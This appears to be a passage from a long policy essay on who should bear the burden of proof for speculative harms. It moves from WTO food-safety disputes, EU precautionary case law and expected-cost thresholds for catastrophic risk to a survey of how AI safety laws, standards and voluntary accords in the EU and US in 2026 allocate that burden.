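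The panel had asked the EU to prove that the Codex standard would not work, partly because a complainant cannot easily know what another government is trying to achieve. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. It noted that Peru could demand an explanation from the EU and gather more information during the dispute. It also held that the WTO system does not assign the burden of proof based on which side would find it harder to collect evidence.

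Peru met the burden anyway, because there was too little evidence that most European consumers thought "sardines" meant only the one species. Either side could investigate what consumers thought. The Appellate Body's reasoning is less convincing for a case like MGA, where a right to ask for an explanation is no substitute for the data.

The ruling also means that a standard can count as international in such a dispute even if the body did not adopt it by consensus, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The SPS Agreement refers to Codex standards and sets no condition on how Codex voted. The ractopamine limits, which passed by two votes, therefore support the same presumption as a limit that every country accepted.

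### Provisional measures

A separate rule in the SPS Agreement, Article 5.7, allows a country to adopt a measure provisionally when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, based on the pertinent information it has. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

This is close to the reasoning about the gun that may be loaded. The country can act first, but it then has a duty to investigate the risk. The EU's complaint about ractopamine, that there were too few data to set any limit, is the kind of argument Article 5.7 is meant for. Yet in *EC–Hormones* the EU expressly declined to rely on that article. It defended its ban as a permanent measure supported by adequate evidence, and so gave up the one rule that did not require a full risk assessment.

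*Science in the process of risk regulation under the WTO agreement* lists when a provisional measure is allowed among the questions the agreement does not clearly answer. Later cases have partly answered it. In a 2003 dispute about Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. Evidence may be sufficient for a risk assessment even when many studies disagree, or insufficient when the few that exist agree. Japan lost because scientists had studied the disease at issue for a very long time.

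Evidence that was once sufficient can also become insufficient. When the hormones dispute returned in 2008, a panel said this required a "critical mass" of new evidence. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that test as too rigid, since a serious new study from a respected source might be enough to cast doubt on an earlier assessment.

Article 5.7 requires a country only to seek information, not to obtain it, and the agreement sets no date for the review. In 2003 the EU reclassified its ban on five of the six hormones as provisional, and the ban was still in force more than twenty years later. A provisional safeguard with no deadline can become permanent without anyone proving that it is needed. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but companies that hold the missing data could then withhold it until the safeguard expired.

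### Uncertain or purely hypothetical

Even a cautious regime has to exclude some fears, or no product could be sold. In *EC–Hormones* the Appellate Body excluded the uncertainty that remains because science can never prove that a substance will not cause harm. But it refused to set a minimum size for a risk, and it told panels to remember that responsible governments commonly act with caution when people may die. A government may even rely on a minority opinion if it is "a divergent scientific view coming from qualified and respected scientists" (quoted by the University of Reading).

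The EU's Court of First Instance made a similar distinction in 2002. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU withdrew its authorisation, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer sued and lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified the withdrawal.

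Under the court's test, as quoted in *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on its case law, regulators do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that they may not aim for zero risk. The Court of First Instance (2002) ruled the same day on a parallel challenge by Alpharma, which made another antibiotic. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in *Greenham and Abel* (2004). A country must make a detailed assessment from the most reliable data available, and if real uncertainty remains, it can act without waiting for full proof.

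The line is easy to apply at the extremes. If the only objection to a feed additive is that no study can rule out harm, the same objection applies to ordinary foods such as carrots. Virginiamycin was different because researchers had already found resistant bacteria in treated animals, and disagreed about whether the resistance would spread to people and make their infections harder to treat.

Most disputed risks fall between "mere conjecture" and proof, where the phrase gives little help. Pfizer's case involved a chain of events, from resistance in animals to the failure of a patient's treatment. Scientists had good evidence for the first link and much less for the last. Almost any fear could qualify if evidence for one link were enough, because the first step in a long chain is often commonplace, but requiring evidence for every link would bring back the demand for proof that the court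 rejected.

A useful test of an objection is whether a feasible study could reduce the uncertainty. A larger trial would do much to answer the statistician's objection to the scan-reading trial, but no amount of research would satisfy the carrot objection. The objection to standalone ML-KEM is harder to classify. Objectors could cite many broken schemes of the same general kind, which is more than conjecture, but they had no mechanism to describe, and no single experiment would show whether someone will find an attack in 2040.

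A threshold probability would be clearer. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) argues that the EU courts have already followed a "quantitative threshold approach" when someone complains that a regulation protects people too little. The article considers this legally defensible but not true to the nature of the precautionary principle. A threshold works for benzene, where one can count workers, exposures and deaths. For a harm that has never happened, the two sides would first have to agree on its probability, which is usually what they are arguing about.

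## Severe harms whose probability is unknown

Two sides that disagree about the probability of a harm may still agree that it is high enough to justify a safeguard. They can calculate the minimum probability from the cost of the safeguard and the size of the harm, using simple algebra. But the calculation doesn't help if people mean different things when they call a harm speculative.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

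Some harms have a known but low probability. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Governments still pay to assess the danger, because an impact could kill more than a billion people.

For other harms, someone can describe how the harm would happen or point to similar cases, but there is no record from which to calculate its probability. One example is an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers.

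People also call a harm speculative when it has no credible mechanism, like the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world.

Below, a *speculative harm* is one that nobody has observed and that has no agreed probability, but that an argument or mechanism supports. An unknown probability isn't necessarily low, and a committee that uses one word for all three cases can easily forget this.

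The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that decision theorists speak of *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and *ignorance* when they don't know all the outcomes. Most real disputes fall between risk and uncertainty. Few cryptographers would put the chance of a break in ML-KEM by 2040 at 90%, or at one in a trillion, and even a range that wide is sometimes enough to base a decision on.

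### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could install extra air filters. Let *C* be the cost of the filters, *H* the harm if a virus escapes, *p* the probability of that harm without the filters, and *e* the share of it that the filters would prevent. Without the filters, the expected loss is *pH*. With them, the laboratory pays *C* and still faces the part of the harm that the filters don't prevent, so the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. The filters are worth buying if

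*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H* < *pH*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

If the filters cost $10 million and would prevent half the harm, the threshold depends on how bad an escape would be:

| Result of an escape | Harm | The filters are worth buying if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Local outbreak** | $1 billion | 1 in 50 |
| **National epidemic** | $100 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| **Pandemic** | $10 trillion | 1 in 500,000 |

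Now suppose one virologist puts the probability of an escape at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. On either estimate, the filters are worth buying if an escape would cause a pandemic and too expensive if it would cause only a local outbreak. The virologists need to settle their disagreement only if the harm would fall somewhere between those two.

Price (2023) uses the title *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for the principle that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and argues that anyone who wants to set such a danger aside needs a very strong case. Even with a lower threshold, whoever wants the filters has to convince the laboratory that the probability is above it, much as OSHA had to show a significant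 risk after *Benzene*.

One way the calculation can mislead is that people tend to leave forgone benefits out of *C*. Suppose a regulator delays a medicine for a year to run a further trial. The trial would prevent half the harm from a side effect that could kill 100,000 people. If the regulator counts only the price of the trial, and that money could have saved two lives elsewhere, the threshold is 2/50,000, or 1 in 25,000. But if 1,000 patients will die for lack of the medicine during the delay, the threshold is about 1 in 50.

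The value of *e* is often a guess too. If the filters prevent only 1% of the harm instead of half, every threshold in the table rises fiftyfold. The formula also compares the filters only with doing nothing, although better training for the staff might achieve as much for less money.

It also treats a certain loss as equivalent to a gamble with the same average loss. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives the choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses slightly less on average, but most people would rather lose the $20, which is why they buy insurance. A committee that shares this attitude would buy the filters at a probability somewhat below the threshold. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this caution, which applies even when the probabilities are known, from the view that people who lack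 precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were against them.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. That figure does not account for *C* or *e*, so it can help to show that a danger deserves study but not that a particular safeguard is worth having. It is also unclear whether one flight would correspond to, for example, one model, one year or one conversation, and the limit would be far stricter for some of these than for others.

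### When the safety argument is wrong

Very low probabilities are hard to trust. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, that is the chance of a catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The first term is the report's figure multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. If both probabilities in the second term are one in a thousand, their product is one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

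Careful work probably goes wrong at least once in a thousand times. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even people who know that the stakes are high make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

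The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the particle collider. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create "strange matter", which might then convert the whole planet into strange matter too. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

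The safety argument did have a flaw. Arguments of this kind rely on the fact that natural collisions, many at higher energies, have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had already run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be left to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held.

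Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely this disaster would have to be to keep expected deaths to 1,000 or fewer. With about 6.5 billion people alive, its probability could be at most 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

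The result depends almost entirely on that last probability, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it is. A flaw in a safety argument weakens the support for the claim that the collider is safe, but it does not show that the collider is dangerous. Someone who saw no independent reason to expect a black hole could therefore reasonably choose a figure well below 0.15%.

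Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, the physicists who assessed the black holes, strengthened their case by combining three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, but only black holes that lost their charge could be dangerous when made by a collider and harmless when made in nature. Even if both arguments were wrong, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The real chance is higher because the arguments share some physics.

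According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument can justify that much confidence, because the chance that someone made a mistake is far larger.

The same correction lowers the most alarming estimates. If someone argues that a disaster is 99.9% certain, allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed will usually lower that figure.

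A committee can apply the lesson without putting numbers into the formula. When someone says a risk is negligible, the committee can ask who else has checked the reasoning and whether a separate argument leads to the same answer. Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing a "red team" to argue that the risk is real.

### Pascal's mugging

As *H* grows, the threshold *C*/(*eH*) falls towards zero, so anyone who can invent a large enough harm can justify any safeguard. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a story about a thief who claims to have magical powers and offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the thief has such powers and will keep the promise. The thief promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected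 net gain nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

In a standards committee, an objector might play the thief's part by saying that a new electrical plug could somehow lead to human extinction. If the other members reply that the chance is one in a quadrillion, the objector can count more future generations among the victims until the plug fails the calculation.

A burden of production prevents this. Before anyone multiplies, the objector must explain how the plug could cause extinction and give some reason to believe the explanation. As Ord and colleagues say about dropping a pencil, without a plausible mechanism the world seems just as likely to end because someone *didn't* drop it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A mechanism gives a reason to expect the harm with the plug and not without it.

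The objector doesn't need to supply a probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik holds that scientific arguments can make a threat plausible in other ways, such as by analogy, precedent or coherence with what scientists already know.

The requirement does not stop every mugger. The one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* has a mechanism, though an extremely weak one. That mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic but minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. A committee could ignore probabilities below a fixed level or limit the harms it counts, but any particular limit would be partly arbitrary.

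Price replies that the Pascal's mugging objection is irrelevant to AI because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection well, but it makes the case depend on whether those estimates are credible, and the size of the harm is no evidence that they are.

### Which mistake would be worse

Philosophers of science call the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*, and some of them see it as a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety than of danger. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. No evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose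 of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The philosopher Heather Douglas applies this argument to dioxin, a toxic chemical. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes her example before criticising the argument. Toxicologists who test whether dioxin gives animals cancer have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which industry pays for, while missed effects damage public health. The toxicologists' choice therefore helps determine who will suffer from their mistakes.

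One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that scientists can set their standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone. In their view, bringing in social values encourages wishful thinking and makes agreement harder, because people disagree about values.

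But they also separate what science should accept from what people should do. Even if they are right about science, a standards committee must still decide how much evidence it needs before it publishes a limit. The committee could ask its scientific advisers to judge the evidence by ordinary scientific standards, and then it could state openly how certain it wants to be.

The case for putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is safe also requires the premise that wrongly calling it safe would be worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. That isn't always true. Douglas, as Price quotes her, notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. During an epidemic, wrongly rejecting a safe ventilator could kill more people than approving a slightly unreliable one.

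### The value of waiting

Another argument for caution is that some decisions can't be undone. If a mistake would be permanent and better evidence is coming, it can make sense to wait even when acting now looks profitable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land.

Suppose a government could build a dam that would flood a valley. There is a 50% chance that the valley contains a plant of great medical value, in which case the dam would cause a net loss of $80 million. Otherwise, it would bring a net gain of $100 million. Building now therefore has an expected gain of $10 million. A survey would show within a year whether the plant is there, but the delay would reduce the dam's value by $10 million. If the plant isn't there, the government builds late and gains $90 million. If it is, the government doesn't build and loses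 nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of $45 million.

All the benefit of waiting comes from the survey. If nobody carries it out, the government will have lost $10 million and will know no more next year than it does now. That is a reason to require an investigation during any delay, as trade law does for provisional measures.

The argument for caution is weaker if waiting also does permanent harm, as when patients die before a drug becomes available. It is strongest when the cautious option imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. For example, a website can drop the second layer of hybrid encryption at any time, but it can't add that layer to traffic someone has already recorded.

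### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle brings these ideas into law and policy, though people disagree about what it requires. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify who must prove what.

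The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also sets no standard of proof, although critics sometimes assume that it requires proponents to prove safety with absolute certainty. The proponent here is whoever wants to carry out the activity, who may not be the person who proposes a text to a committee.

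Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, under which any scientifically plausible threat calls for strict regulation, gives no guidance because it forbids every option. It would rule out both delaying a drug, which leaves some patients untreated, and approving it, which exposes others to side effects. Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction partly because of *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They see a new side effect as a loss but a delayed cure only as a missed gain.

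Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, like Rio's. Some people reject even these, though they may sound obvious. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly action on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. Sunstein would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. A committee that followed this advice could respond to a speculative harm with something between a ban and doing nothing.

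The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save a stronger principle by limiting when it applies. Gardiner starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is much too timid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner would use it only if four conditions hold:

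- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Hybrid encryption comes close to meeting these conditions, because people give up little by keeping the second layer. A new medicine usually fails the second condition, because patients care a lot about being cured. Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the choice is easy when the conditions hold. Many other rules would recommend the same thing, so Gardiner's principle offers little help with the hard trade-offs that regulators usually face.

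Steel's version of the precautionary principle starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty should not justify inaction against serious threats. A committee then specifies the harm, the evidence needed and the precaution. Steel also requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not count against that same precaution. If several precautions pass this test, the committee should prefer the cheaper ones.

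Suppose a committee wants to ban a food preservative because one study of cells in a dish suggests that it could cause cancer. Without the preservative, more people would die of food poisoning. A rule against anything that might kill people forbids both the preservative and the ban, so it fails Steel's first test. The committee can then demand stronger evidence of harm until the rule forbids only one of them. If doctors have documented the food poisoning well, the cell study will fail the stricter standard first, and the rule will forbid only the ban.

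This answers the objection that precaution contradicts itself, and it shows that precaution doesn't always favour restriction. But if the evidence for the two dangers is equally good, no evidence threshold will distinguish them, and the committee must compare how many people each would harm.

Another way to soften the principle is to share the burden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal in which people who want to regulate an activity must bring some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponents must supply information about it. This is close to a split burden and, like REACH, gives proponents a reason to study the activity.

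### Stopping harmful acts without stopping useful ones

People who agree that a harm is severe can still disagree about how many useful activities are worth giving up to prevent it. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) builds this trade-off into the standard of proof. A court that requires less evidence to hold someone liable deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages useful acts by people who fear being held liable by mistake, such as doctors who avoid high-risk patients.

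Kaplow concludes that courts should require little evidence when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and few useful acts are at stake, and a lot of evidence in the opposite case. The usual civil standard of "more likely than not" does not depend on these factors. Kaplow compares it to choosing surgery whenever a patient is more than 50% likely to have a disease, regardless of how the operation would affect people with and without the disease.

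Licensing works differently because the regulator decides directly what may go ahead. Suppose companies apply to sell 1,000 products, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are safe. A warning sign appears in tests of 40% of the harmful products and 10% of the safe ones, so the regulator sees it in 20 harmful products and 95 safe ones. A product with the sign is only about 17% likely to be harmful, so a regulator who rejected only products that were more likely than not to be harmful would approve all 115.

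But if each harmful product would do $100 million of net damage and each safe one would bring $10 million of benefit, banning all 115 would prevent $2 billion of damage and give up $950 million of benefit. The ban would be worthwhile even though most of the products are safe. If each harmful product would do only $40 million of net damage, the ban would prevent $800 million of damage and would not be worthwhile.

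This simple version assumes that every company applies. If proving safety is expensive, some companies with useful products won't apply, and the regulator will never see the benefits lost because of the rule.

Kaplow's method is hard to apply to a speculative harm, because nobody knows how many of the 1,000 products are harmful or how often a harmful one would show the warning sign. Researchers can estimate the second figure without waiting for a disaster by building products with deliberate defects, testing them under safe conditions, and counting how many defects the tests catch.

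## How current AI safety rules divide the burden

No AI safety rule in force at the end of 2026 depends on how many dangerous systems a test would catch. Most rules require developers to document how they manage severe risks, but few require them to convince anyone else that those risks are acceptable.

Suppose a developer announces that it will hold back any model that correctly answers more than 60% of the questions in a test of virology laboratory skills. A *duty to publish* requires the developer to announce such a rule and usually to follow it, while a *duty to show safety* requires it to convince someone that a model scoring 59% is safe enough to release. A duty to publish imposes a burden of production but no burden of persuasion, so the developer can meet it with a very lenient limit as long as it discloses that limit.

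### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that puts the system on the market, known as the provider, must reduce the risks to an acceptable level and write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The provider thus bears the burden of persuasion, but for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, it checks its own system, signs a declaration and starts selling. A national authority may ask for the documents later. A company that registers a paint additive under REACH is in much the same position.

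These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason for the change was that the technical standards were late. Anyone who wanted to avoid the duties therefore gained from the standards committee's delays, whether or not anybody slowed the work on purpose.

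A design already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as the provider does not change it significantly. American law treated chemicals on sale in 1976 similarly.

### The presumption of conformity

The AI Act describes its requirements in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards supply the details. The European Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each standard. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and from then on AI systems that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers.

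The presumption shifts the burden of persuasion. Without a listed standard, the seller of the applicant-ranking software has to show that its own way of measuring accuracy satisfies the Act. If there is a listed standard, the seller only has to show that it followed it, and an authority that disagrees must explain what is wrong. The authority can still win by arguing that the standard itself falls short, and it can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but endangers people.

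The first AI standard to carry the presumption is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, mainly to satisfy Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". A company with excellent procedures can still sell software that wrongly rejects applicants who took time off to raise children, and the presumption from EN 18286 does not cover the software's accuracy.

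The standards closer to safety are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. The cybersecurity draft reached that stage on 7 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for 12 January 2027. The draft on logging, or automatically recording what a system does, reached enquiry on 28 May, more than 15 months after the catalogue's due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication for 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes three months to list the logging standard, as with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first duties begin. If the standards fail to appear, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption.

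To save time, CEN and CENELEC weakened the position of objectors. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry and then a formal vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can be published straight after a positive enquiry, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. But an expert may convince the whole committee that a test method is faulty and still see it published, and the standard will carry the presumption of conformity if the Commission lists it. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft that needs technical changes normally goes to another vote before publication.

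Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, also allows a *formal objection* to a harmonised standard on the ground that it does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The objector must explain the gap in detail but doesn't have to show that anyone will suffer harm. The Commission consults experts and decides whether to list the standard, restrict its listing or remove it. If the standard is already listed, the presumption of conformity stands until the Commission decides.

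Only a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection to a standard. A disability charity that finds a flaw in a standard on hiring software would have to persuade one of them to object. The AI Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a particular product, but the charity would then have to deal with the flaw one product at a time.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

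The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so could pose "systemic risk", if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject an unsubstantiated argument. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and the stricter duties apply by default.

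Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept, test the model, and leave a margin for error. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies this finding and describes when the justification would no longer hold. In many cases, outside evaluators must also test the model.

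This is the closest any current AI law comes to requiring developers to show that their models are safe. A developer with the 60% limit on virology questions would have to explain to the AI Office why it chose 60%. But the developer still chooses the limit and can release the model without the AI Office's approval. Often, millions of people will already be using the model when an official reads the justification and finds it weak.

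A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, but the Code carries no presumption of conformity, as the European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments. A developer that rejects the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must show that it complies by other adequate means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

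The most useful channel for objectors is a panel of independent scientists, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to prove that the risk is real. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer, but they need to give reasons and evidence.

### California, New York and Illinois

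California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish information. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, but the developer does not have to follow any particular one.

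The developer must follow its framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. The developer in the virology example would break the law if it released a model that scored 65%, but probably not if it first raised its published limit to 70% and gave its reasons.

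SB 53 does split the burden of proof, but in claims by employees who say they were punished for reporting a risk. Suppose an engineer reports a catastrophic risk and is fired. If the engineer shows by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. California's legislators were evidently willing to put a demanding burden on AI companies when the companies held the evidence, but they did not do so for model safety.

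New York came closer to requiring developers to prove safety. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this clause and brought the law nearer to California's. Even the original clause did not require developers to prove safety in advance, so in a lawsuit the state would probably have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

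Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028, so someone must review the developer's evidence. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much an audit changes the burden depends on what the auditor must assess. Checking whether the developer ran its virology test can reveal a broken promise, but the auditor can identify a bad framework only if they may also ask whether the test would detect a dangerous model.

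### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

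The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committee should also aim to have met by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

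Under the accord, a company nominally has to convince an auditor, which is more than California requires. But the company picks the auditor, writes the standards and faces no legal penalty if the auditor is unconvinced. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they have in effect started a standards committee of the companies it will cover.

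Even less is public about a second federal scheme. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary process in which the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). According to Nolan (2026), the government has kept the resulting framework private, and smaller developers have objected. In a September coalition letter, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot know what a developer has to show or what happens if it shows nothing.

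### International standards and NIST

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, under the same procedures as their other committees. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate must satisfy an auditor that it has assessed its risks and acted on the results. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the certificate is evidence of orderly management but little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

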